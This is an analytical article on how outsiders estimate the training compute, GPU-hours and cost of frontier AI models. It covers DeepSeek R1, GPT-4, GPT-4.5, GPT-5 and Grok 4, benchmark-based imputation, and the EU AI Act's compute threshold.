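V3 looks far less ordinary when compared with Llama 3.1 405B. Meta released Llama five months before V3, and at $2 per GPU-hour its final run would have cost $62 million. If costs fell by a factor of 4 each year, that would drop to about $35 million by December 2024. V3 cost $5.6 million and appeared to be the better model. Karpathy and Amodei came away with very different impressions of the same run because Karpathy compared it with Llama and Amodei compared it with Sonnet. Meta had trained a dense model, so at least part of the 11-fold difference in cost probably reflects the compute its design required rather than the field's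 progress over those five months.

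## DeepSeek-R1: an estimate made before the cost was published

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, and it roughly matched OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, on benchmarks. R1 has the same architecture as V3, and DeepSeek trained it from V3's base model. The accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), described the method but at first gave no GPU-hours or cost. Epoch AI estimated the cost from what the paper did contain. DeepSeek published its own figures that September, so readers can check each step of the estimate.

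Most of the added training was reinforcement learning. The model receives a question with a checkable solution, such as a competition maths problem, and writes several answers. A program scores each answer, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running the model's code against tests. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers that scored above the average for that question more likely, and the updated model answers new questions. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced DeepSeek's version of this method, GRPO, which takes less compute than the usual version because it doesn't need a second large model to predict the scores.

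DeepSeek first applied GRPO directly to V3's base model and called the result R1-Zero. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand tidied examples, many of them written by R1-Zero. It then ran a round of reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning and a second round of reinforcement learning.

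### Epoch AI's operation count

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own training text, and developers rarely publish how much it wrote. The estimator has to build up the number of tokens:

tokens = steps × questions per step × answers per question × tokens per answer

Epoch AI found only two of these four inputs in the R1 paper:

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | Charts in the R1 paper |
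| Tokens per answer, on average | 4,000 | A chart in the R1 paper |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | DeepSeek's earlier maths work |
| Answers per question | 64 | DeepSeek's earlier maths work |

They multiply to 2.1 trillion tokens. The usual 6 FLOP per active parameter per token did not quite fit, because V3 compresses its attention data in a way that saves memory but adds arithmetic when the model writes text. Epoch AI calculated that attention takes about as much arithmetic as the parameters do once there are around 5,000 earlier tokens to look back at. (For Llama 3 70B this happens at around 50,000.) It therefore counted 4 FLOP for writing each token instead of 2, and added the usual 4 for the backward pass:

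2.1 trillion tokens × 37 billion active parameters × 8 ≈ 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, a little under a fifth of V3's pre-training compute. If the GPUs were as efficient as in pre-training, that would take about 500,000 GPU-hours and cost about $1 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

Two cross-checks seemed to support the result. DeepSeek's public service generated about 50 tokens per second for each user, and at that speed 8,000 successive answers of 4,000 tokens take 7 to 8 days, a reasonable length for a training run. DeepSeek also sold V3's output for $1.10 per million tokens at full price and $0.30 at a discount, so 2.1 trillion tokens would have cost a customer between $600,000 and $2.3 million. But the price check reused the estimate's token count, so it couldn't reveal an error in that count.

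The paper gave even less detail about R1's later stages. If Epoch AI had assumed that the second phase of reinforcement learning cost as much as the first, its total would have doubled to $2 million. It kept the figure at $1 million because the number of questions it had assumed per step might be too high, and it thought the estimate was about equally likely to be too high or too low. It named the number of questions per step as its largest source of uncertainty and thought 512 was quite plausible, which would have halved the estimate.

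### What DeepSeek disclosed

The training settings appeared in Nature on 17 September 2025, when Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, described each stage. The supplement to that article and the later version of *DeepSeek-R1* contain the costs:

| Stage | H800 GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
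| R1-Zero | 512 | 198 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | Not stated | Not stated | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 | 80 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek describes the 80 hours as "about 4 days", but four days are 96 hours and would cost $98,000. The table leaves out preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 GPUs. It also leaves out V3's pre-training, so Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* presented the $294,000 as an addition to the roughly $6 million for the base model.

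Whether R1-Zero belongs in the cost of R1 depends on how that cost is defined. DeepSeek used R1-Zero's answers to make R1's first fine-tuning examples, but didn't continue training from R1-Zero itself. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* put the full cost in its headline but reported that R1 had trained for 80 hours on 512 chips. That training comes to $82,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A reader who divided the headline cost by those chip-hours would get an hourly price of about $7.

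Epoch AI's $1 million estimate was 3.4 times the published cost of everything after V3, and about 5 times the cost of R1-Zero alone. Epoch AI was right that reinforcement learning had cost much less than pre-training. If the R1-series model that DeepSeek used in V3's post-training took as many GPU-hours as R1 did, including it would raise V3's total of 2.79 million GPU-hours by about 5%.

### A hundred times fewer answers

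The inputs were much further off than the total:

| | Epoch AI | Disclosed | Epoch AI ÷ disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 | 0.77 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 | 4 |
| Answers in the whole run | 524 million | 5.3 million | 98 |

The estimated number of steps was a fair reading of the January paper, in which R1-Zero reached 71.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. In the Nature article, it reached 77.9% in a longer run, during which DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length after step 8,200 and performance jumped.

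Epoch AI may have got the number of questions wrong because it misunderstood the term "batch size". Guo and colleagues describe 32 questions with 16 answers each as a batch size of 512, so they count answers. Epoch AI took the batch size of 1,024 in DeepSeek's earlier work to mean 1,024 questions. If DeepSeek was already counting answers then, the earlier setting was 16 questions with 64 answers each. With that setting, Epoch AI would have estimated 33 billion tokens for the R1-Zero run, only about one and a half times the number implied by the disclosed settings.

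R1-Zero generated 5.3 million answers, or 21 billion tokens at Epoch AI's average of 4,000 tokens per answer. At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, this took 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a hundredth of the estimate. The run's 101,376 GPU-hours could have supplied 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP at the H800's BF16 peak, so utilisation was only 1.7%. V3's pre-training reached 35%, calculated the same way.

Both the average answer length and the 8 FLOP are uncertain. Guo and colleagues show answer lengths only in a chart, and the extra steps at the end of the run produced longer answers than Epoch AI could have seen in January. The 8 FLOP is probably too low because it assumes that training reuses the forward pass made while writing an answer. DeepSeek's system writes the answers with one program and trains with another, which has to run its own forward pass. A third program runs the answers through the reference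 model, an older copy of the model used to keep the new one from changing too quickly. These two extra passes add 2 FLOP each, for a total of 12.

| Tokens per answer | FLOP per active parameter per token | Training compute | Utilisation (BF16 peak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 8 | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 1.7% |
| 4,000 | 12 | 9.5 × 10²¹ | 2.6% |
| 8,000 | 8 | 1.3 × 10²² | 3.5% |
| 8,000 | 12 | 1.9 × 10²² | 5.2% |

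The last two rows understate the compute used for attention, which grows with length. But DeepSeek cut answers off at 32,768 tokens, and at 65,536 after step 8,200. Even if every answer had reached the limit, utilisation would have been 22% without counting attention, well below V3's 35%.

Guo and colleagues equate the 10,400 steps with 1.6 passes through the training questions, which implies a set of 208,000. But *DeepSeek-R1* lists only about 88,000 reasoning questions. R1-Zero may have used a larger set than the listed one. If it instead made 1.6 passes through the 88,000, it produced fewer than half as many answers as it would have with 208,000, and utilisation was even lower.

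Epoch AI assumed about 98 times too many tokens, which raised the cost, and about 20 times too much useful work per GPU-hour, which lowered it. The errors partly cancelled, leaving an estimate about 5 times too high. Correcting only the token count would have made the estimate worse, because 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP at V3's pre-training speed takes 5,100 GPU-hours and costs about $10,000, a twentieth of what DeepSeek reported. Epoch AI had considered a utilisation of around 5%, a fifth of that in pre-training, but dismissed it as unrealistic. Under Epoch AI's own hardware assumption, the disclosed figures imply about 1%.

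### Waiting for the longest answer

In pre-training, a GPU processes thousands of tokens of existing text at once. When a model writes an answer, it has to finish each token before starting the next. The GPU reads the parameters from memory again for every new token, and this takes up most of its time unless it is generating many answers at once.

The disclosed settings suggest a second cause. DeepSeek had the model write 8,192 answers at a time, split them into 16 batches of 512, and updated the parameters once per batch. The 10,400 steps therefore make up 650 such rounds, which averaged about 18 minutes each over the 198 hours. At 50 tokens per second, an average answer of 4,000 tokens takes 80 seconds, one of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes, and one of 65,536 takes 22 minutes. The updates can't begin until the last answer is finished, so most of the cluster may have been idle for much of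 each round.

If at least one answer in every round reached the limit, generating the answers alone would have taken 143 of the 198 hours. The answer lengths are a guess, and DeepSeek may have generated more than 50 tokens per second, since it used a method that drafts several tokens ahead. DeepSeek's engineers do say they worked to reduce the completion time of the longest answers. They also had to move each copy of the model out of GPU memory after its phase and load the next one.

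This explains how Epoch AI's time check came so close. Epoch AI predicted 7 to 8 days, and the run took 8.25 on a quarter as many GPUs as it had in mind. It assumed 8,000 rounds, each lasting as long as an average answer. The run had 650 rounds, each probably lasting as long as its longest answer. Multiplying the number of rounds by the time per round gives similar totals in both cases by coincidence.

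Epoch AI cautiously assumed that the second phase took as much compute as the first, but the later stages took less. Guo and colleagues report 1,700 steps for the final round of reinforcement learning but give no total for the round before it. At R1-Zero's pace of about 52 steps an hour, R1's 80 hours would allow about 4,200 steps in all. Fine-tuning took little of that time. Epoch AI's figures of 800,000 examples, 8,000 tokens each and two passes come to about 2,300 GPU-hours at V3's pre-training speed, so it was reasonable for Epoch AI to call the compute for fine-tuning negligible.

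### What carries over to other models

The hardware count works for pre-training because utilisation varies little between large runs, but it would have failed badly for R1-Zero. Someone who knew the exact GPU-hours and assumed the usual 30 to 50% utilisation of the BF16 peak would have estimated between 1.1 and 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, at least 5 times more than any row of the table above. The operation count did no better, because two of its four factors were guesses and their errors multiplied. Epoch AI's FLOP figure was 32 to 97 times too high, outside even the factor of 31 it allows for "Speculative" entries in its database.

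R1-Zero used less than 1% of the FLOP of V3's pre-training but 3.6% of the GPU-hours of V3's final training run. The share of a model's training that was reinforcement learning therefore depends heavily on whether it is measured in FLOP or GPU-hours. GPU-hours are the safer starting point for estimating cost, and an outsider who lacks them can at least estimate how long each round of answers took. To estimate FLOP, an outsider needs the number of answers and their average length, and should count the extra forward passes.

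This is one run by a company doing this at scale for the first time, and its low utilisation may not be typical of later systems. Even so, assuming the wrong utilisation could cause a large error. Reflection used roughly 7 million GPU-hours for reinforcement learning on its Beam model, and assuming 4% utilisation instead of 40% lowers the compute estimate by a factor of 10.

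## GPT-4, GPT-5 and Grok 4: estimating models whose makers publish no figures

OpenAI has not published the size or training compute of GPT-4, released in March 2023, or of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, released in 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has described the training of its Grok models only in loose terms. Estimators have instead worked from leaks, benchmark scores and the sizes of known clusters. They have no official figures to check their results against, whereas DeepSeek eventually published enough about R1 for outsiders to see where their estimate had gone wrong.

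### GPT-4, from a leak

The usual figures for GPT-4 come from the summer of 2023. In June, George Hotz, the founder of the driving-software company Comma.ai, claimed that GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each. On 10 July, Patel and Wong (2023) gave SemiAnalysis's paying subscribers a much fuller description in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. In the free part of the article, they attribute the description to "many sources" without naming them.

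The details soon leaked onto Twitter and Pastebin. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) lists about 1.8 trillion parameters in total, 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two experts in use at a time, and 13 trillion training tokens. *GPT-4 Tokens*, a repost of the leak, has the hardware: about 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days at 32 to 36% MFU. An A100 peaks at 312 TFLOP/s in 16-bit formats, so the hardware calculation is:

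25,000 GPUs × 90 to 100 days × 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.32 to 0.36 ≈ 1.9 to 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The leak gives 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI lists 2.1 × 10²⁵.

The operation count of 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP fits too. Two experts have 222 billion parameters, and multiplying these by 13 trillion tokens and by six gives 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Reaching the full count takes 276 billion active parameters, so the parts of the model that every token passes through, such as attention, would need about 54 billion. Sixteen experts plus 54 billion shared parameters make 1.83 trillion, which matches the leaked total. The leaked numbers are therefore consistent with each other, but they could still be wrong, since a single mistaken source could have calculated them all from each other.

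*100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) kept the estimate of 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 to 100 days but reduced the cluster to about 20,000 A100s. Reaching the same total with fewer GPUs would require 40 to 44% utilisation, which suggests that SemiAnalysis calculated the total from the model's size and number of training tokens, not from the hardware. In *A Really Big Computer*, Hotz (writing as geohot, 2023) calculated 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP from 25,000 A100s running for 90 days, which implies a utilisation of about 50%.

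It's hard to tell how many independent sources there are. The Decoder reported that Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the AI software project PyTorch, replied to Hotz that he "might have heard the same" and that such information gets passed around. Hotz and SemiAnalysis agree on the total (8 × 220 billion is 1.76 trillion) but disagree on the number of experts, so they may have heard two versions of one rumour. In 2024, Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, wrote of "GPT-4-1.8T" in a post about Nvidia's new chips. Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* took this as possible confirmation, and noted that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied the figure. Fan worked for OpenAI's chip supplier and had once been an intern at OpenAI, so he may have known the figure, but he may also have been repeating the published rumour.

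If the leak is right, the estimate is quite good. Running 20,000 to 25,000 GPUs for 90 to 100 days at the usual 30 to 50% utilisation gives 1.5 to 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But Epoch AI's "Speculative" label for GPT-4 allows for a factor of 31 either way, or 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of that range is there in case the second-hand inputs are wrong. The low end is implausible, since it is about as much compute as Meta used to train the smallest Llama 3 model a year later. In its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI puts GPT-4 in a middle category, "low-precision", which seems to fit the evidence better.

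### Four prices for GPT-4

The leaked cost of the run is $63 million, at $1 per A100-hour. That works out to 63 million GPU-hours, or 105 days on 25,000 GPUs, slightly longer than the 90 to 100 days given in the leak.

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of frontier models in three ways: the amortised cost of the final training run, the rental cost of that run, and the cost of the model's whole development, including experiments and research staff pay.

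They recommend the amortised cost. With the leaked figures for GPT-4, the calculation goes roughly like this:

1. An A100 cost about $15,000 in 2020. The rest of the server multiplies this by 1.66, and the network between servers by another 1.23, which makes $30,600 per GPU. For 25,000 GPUs, that is $770 million.
2. Hardware loses value as better chips come out. Cottier and colleagues use a rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, meaning that a chip keeps 72% of its value after one year. Buyers could get A100s from about August 2020, and GPT-4's training began around May 2022. By then each GPU was worth 57% of its original price, or $17,400.
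3. During the run, the GPUs go on losing value, at a rate of 32% a year of what they were worth at the start. (The true loss over a full year is 28%, because the value shrinks along the way, but over a few months the difference is tiny.) In 95 days, each GPU loses about $1,460. For 25,000 GPUs, the loss is $36.5 million.
4. Energy is the power the servers and cooling draw, multiplied by the hours and the price of electricity. It averages 9% of the total in the paper, which brings GPT-4 to about $40 million.

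Cottier and colleagues report $40 million for the run and $800 million for buying the hardware, very close to the results of these steps. The run's figure is much smaller because step 3 charges GPT-4 for only 95 days of the cluster's life and assigns the rest to whatever the GPUs do before and after. This is fair for a company that keeps its GPUs busy all the time. If they stood idle for half of their working lives, each useful hour would cost about twice as much.

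Estimates based on rental prices were, on average, about twice as high as those based on amortisation. Rental prices include the cloud company's profit, and the largest developers either own their hardware or negotiate prices privately. The $40 million estimate for GPT-4 works out at $0.70 per GPU-hour, below even the $1 in the leak.

Cottier and colleagues found two models whose developers had disclosed enough to test the estimates. Meta recorded 793.5 hours of training for OPT-175B, its attempt to replicate GPT-3, at $2,500 an hour for the cluster. The makers of BLOOM-176B, an open multilingual model, had a grant of €3 million, and the final training run used 37% of the project's energy.

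| Model | Cost from the developers' figures | Rental estimate | Amortised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | $1.98 million | $1.5 million | $0.7 million |
| BLOOM-176B | about $1.2 million | $2.0 million | $0.8–0.9 million |

The rental price was more accurate for OPT, and amortisation was for BLOOM. Both runs were far smaller than GPT-4's, so they are a weak test of whether amortisation is preferable for frontier models.

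For the third approach, the researchers multiplied the compute of the final run by a factor of 1.2 to 4, with a median of 2.2, to account for experiments and failed attempts. This raises the hardware cost of GPT-4 to $90 million. They estimated staff costs from the number of people credited on each model, the share of their time spent on it and typical salaries. GPT-4's 284 contributors cost very roughly $19 million for each year of development, at the paper's median values of 20% of full-time work and $330,000 a year including equity.

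Cottier and colleagues estimated that computing hardware made up 47 to 64% of the development cost of the four models they examined in this way, staff 29 to 49%, and energy 2 to 6%. The hardware share includes 9 to 13% for the network between servers and 15 to 22% for server parts other than the AI chips. Excluding equity lowers the staff share to 19 to 33%. The cost of the final training run alone, which includes no staff, averages 44% for AI chips, 29% for other server parts, 17% for the network and 9% for energy. If hardware was 47 to 64% of GPT-4's development cost, the total was between $140 million and $190 million.

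| Cost of GPT-4 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Final run, amortised hardware and energy | $40 million |
| Final run, rental at the leak's $1 per GPU-hour | $63 million |
| Whole development, hardware and staff | $140–190 million |
| Buying the cluster | $800 million |

The cost of Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, is harder to estimate because Google trained it on its own TPUs, which have no purchase price because Google rents them out but doesn't sell them. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the relevant version cost about $2,200 to manufacture and would have sold for about $12,100 if priced like a comparable GPU. They used the geometric mean, about $5,200. At that price, they put the final run at $30 million, less than GPT-4's, although Epoch AI estimates that Gemini Ultra took more than twice as much compute (5 × 10²⁵ FLOP). Using the higher price would more than double the hardware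 cost and make Gemini Ultra the more expensive model.

The error ranges Cottier and colleagues give are another reason not to rank the two. At 90% confidence, the true amortised cost is between 0.3 and 4 times the estimate for models trained on GPUs, and between 0.2 and 5 times for those trained on TPUs. GPT-4's run could therefore have cost anywhere from $12 million to $160 million. These errors matter less for the growth rate, which they estimate at 2.4 times a year using amortised costs and 2.5 using rental prices. They project from this growth that a training run will cost a billion dollars by 2027.

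### Compute from benchmark scores

For many closed models nobody has leaked a GPU count. Epoch AI has filled some of these gaps by imputation, which here means inferring a model's compute from how well it performs. The procedure begins with models whose compute is known. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) through their scores:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(log₁₀ C − b)))

C is training compute, b is the logarithm of the compute at which a model scores 50%, and a is the steepness of the curve. Solving for compute gives:

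log₁₀ C = b + (1/a) × ln(score / (1 − score))

Suppose a benchmark has a = 2 and b = 24.5. A model that scores 80% then gets an estimate of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a score of 90% gives 4.0 × 10²⁵, and a score of 95% gives 9.4 × 10²⁵. Near the top of the curve, a few points can double the estimate, and a few badly worded questions can lower a model's score by that much. Epoch AI reduces this problem by taking the median over all available benchmarks.

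It tested the method by leaving out a model with known compute, fitting the curves to the rest and estimating the missing one:

| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Estimated ÷ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |

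Across all tests, the method's average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. That is respectable for a method that needs no information about the training. But the tests covered only models whose developers disclosed their compute, and these may differ from the closed models the method is meant for.

The method's main weakness is that its curve assumes a given score always takes about the same compute. A developer with better algorithms or data needs less, so the method overestimates its compute. The worst result in the table is for DeepSeek-V2, an efficient mixture-of-experts model whose compute was overestimated almost fivefold. The error for V3 would probably have been larger. DeepSeek claimed that V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Epoch AI's imputed values are 3.8 × 10²⁵ and 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A similar estimate for V3 would have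 been about 11 times too high.

Epoch AI tries to limit the error by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It chose not to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's training compute this way, because that model came out later than the others and had probably benefited from further progress. It also doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores also depend on how much compute they use while answering. Epoch lists o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only as having probably exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP.

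Imputed values can't show how capability depends on compute. They come from a curve that relates scores to compute, so they fall close to that curve however much compute the models actually used. Including them in a study makes the relationship look tighter than it is. For example, GPT-4o would appear to need about as much compute as Llama to reach the same score, because its estimate was made on that assumption. Epoch AI tells users of its database to exclude these entries from such analyses, and records the estimation method for each model so that they can.

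### The largest cluster and a typical run

Physical limits give a rougher but more independent estimate. Nobody can train on GPUs that don't exist yet, and companies rarely let one run go on for more than a few months. The largest training clusters from mid-2023 to early 2024 had around 20,000 H100s (Meta's had 24,000). If a run on such a cluster lasts four months at 40% utilisation, it comes to:

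20,000 GPUs × 122 days × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about 59 million GPU-hours, or roughly $120 million at $2 per hour. A model released in the first half of 2024 probably didn't take much more. Epoch AI's imputed values for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are about half this, so the two methods are at least compatible.

A real upper bound requires setting every input to its highest plausible value. Six months at 50% utilisation would give 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and training in FP8 could raise that further. The bound can still help rule out much larger claims. Patel and Nishball wrote in June 2024 that several companies were racing to build clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs, so a claim that someone had already trained a model on 300,000 H100s would have been easy to dismiss.

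Outside experts can also estimate compute from a developer's remark about cost. Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI converted this into a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP and recorded 3.4 × 10²⁵, near the middle on a logarithmic scale. The range is wide because the phrase is vague and the price per GPU-hour and the utilisation are guesses.

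GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is the best case for comparing the methods, because Epoch AI has used two of them. Imputation gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In its work on OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI instead estimated the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and the run at 90 to 165 days, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. It used these ranges to calculate a cost, but they can also be turned into FLOP, here at 40% of the BF16 peak:

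| Evidence on GPT-4.5 | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 40,000 H100s for 90 days | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 63,000 H100s for 122 days (middle of both ranges) | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 H100s for 165 days | 5.6 × 10²⁶ |

Even the lowest hardware estimate is almost twice the imputed value, and the middle one is four times as high. A remark by Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, suggests that the hardware estimates are closer. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes him describing the work as "aiming for another 10x jump". If he meant ten times the compute of GPT-4, the run took about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-4.5 was also 10 to 15 times as expensive to use as GPT-4o, which Lockwood reads as a sign of its size. The most likely explanation for the gap is that GPT-4.5's extra compute raised its benchmark scores less than the fitted curves predict. A fourfold error is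 also within the range Epoch AI found in its own tests.

Tootoonchian also said that the compute OpenAI needed for GPT-4.5 "was not available as part of one cluster", so the company trained the model across several. The size of the largest known cluster is therefore no longer an upper bound on a run by a company that can do this. Estimators have to work out how many GPUs the company could connect, which is much harder to see from outside.

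### Did GPT-5 use less compute than GPT-4.5?

Before GPT-5, each whole-numbered GPT model used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that continuing this trend would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training for GPT-5. That would take 100,000 H100s more than nine months at 40% utilisation. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5, and it almost certainly didn't follow the trend.

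Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's, which would make it the first GPT trained with less compute than its predecessor.

Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. For example, a model that took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million and $2 million. The $200 million is not an estimate for GPT-4.5, whose cost a footnote in the same Epoch AI article puts slightly below $500 million. The tenfold saving is also rough, since Epoch AI says it rests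 on limited data and varies with the benchmark.

The new methods let OpenAI beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but it could also have applied them to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI argues that it lacked the time. Reinforcement learning on a very large model is slow because the model has to write so many answers, and it also requires many experiments and a supply of good tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded this as "a big disaster". In Epoch AI's account, OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released that.

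The story is plausible, but it is mostly about motives and includes no GPU count, token count or training time for GPT-5. If OpenAI had found a way to scale up reinforcement learning faster than Epoch AI believes, the same motives would have led to a larger run.

GPT-5 may not have been cheaper to train than GPT-4.5, even if Epoch AI is right that it took fewer FLOP. Reinforcement learning can use GPUs very inefficiently, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero run did. If GPT-5 took 50 million H100-hours of pre-training at 40% utilisation and 135 million of reinforcement learning at 4%, the total would be 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a third of the middle estimate for GPT-4.5. But it would have used the same 185 million GPU-hours as GPT-4.5, at the same rental cost. These inputs are invented to show how a run with less compute can cost as much, and OpenAI's utilisation may well be better than DeepSeek's was. Epoch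 AI limits its claim to the final run, and thinks that GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

Epoch AI expects the dip to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing the compute for reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, a stage that starts at 1% of pre-training compute matches pre-training in eight months, and after that it can only grow as fast as the whole budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, unless a shortage of good data or training tasks prevented it.

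### Grok 3 and Grok 4

xAI has said more than OpenAI about its hardware. Epoch AI estimates 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3, about 22 times GPT-4, from the training time, the available hardware and statements by xAI and Musk. Its list gives this estimate the best of its three precision labels.

Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 246 million H100-hours, the equivalent of running 100,000 H100s for 103 days. It based this on what was known about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. Renting the hardware at $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour gives a median cost of $490 million. Adding the run's share of the hardware's loss in value to the cost of electricity also gives $490 million. This agreement supports the price per hour but not the number of hours, because both calculations use the same 246 million. Epoch AI warns that the public statements behind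 that number are often vague.

The electricity estimate starts with an H100 GPU's maximum draw of 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 2.03 to include the other equipment, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by about three-quarters because training rarely draws the maximum. The result is 1.28 kilowatts per GPU, or about 310 gigawatt-hours over 246 million GPU-hours.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 57% of what 246 million H100-hours could deliver at the BF16 peak, a utilisation above the usual range even for plain pre-training. Against the FP8 peak, it is 29%. The FLOP and H100-hour estimates are easy to reconcile only if xAI did much of the training in FP8. At 40% utilisation in BF16, the hours would yield 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than the estimate for Grok 3.

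xAI did disclose one ratio. According to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, the company said that it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Without knowing the starting amount, an outsider can't do much with this. If reinforcement learning was 1% of Grok 3's compute and pre-training stayed the same, Grok 4's total rises by 9%, to 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in line with Epoch AI's figure. If it was 10%, the total rises by 90%, to 8.7 × 10²⁶.

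In July 2026, a year after the model's release, Grok 4's training run was still the largest in Epoch AI's summary of known models. Larger runs may well have taken place, but no comparable public estimate seems to exist for any closed model released in 2026, so Epoch AI's prediction about GPT-6 remains untested. Many of the 2024 estimates were imputed from benchmark scores, a method that no longer works for the leading models because they now get much of their ability from reinforcement learning.

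### The European threshold

Some of these estimates matter legally because the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of such models have extra duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, developers should count the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. They may calculate the total from hardware usage or from the model's size and number of training tokens, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

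A developer knows its own utilisation, so it can usually estimate compute within the margin of error. If an outsider has the exact GPU-hours but assumes 40% utilisation when the true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, that uncertainty alone accounts for most of the margin. Epoch AI's 2025 list has 33 models at or above the threshold and another 22 that Epoch couldn't confidently rule out.

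An error in the estimate for one model can also carry over to the estimate for another. Inflection, a smaller AI company, said it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold, while Hotz's estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ would put it at 1.2 × 10²⁵, just over. Epoch AI settled on 1.0 × 10²⁵, because training the older Inflection-2 had taken that much and the new model was better.

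## OpenAI and Anthropic: converting gigawatts and cloud bills into chip counts

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a list of the chips it uses. Both rent nearly all their computing from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so chipmakers' sales figures don't show their share either. Outsiders know more about how much electricity the rented data centres can draw and how much the two companies pay for cloud computing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts these figures into chip counts for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. The counts cover every chip a developer can use for research, training or serving customers, including idle ones.

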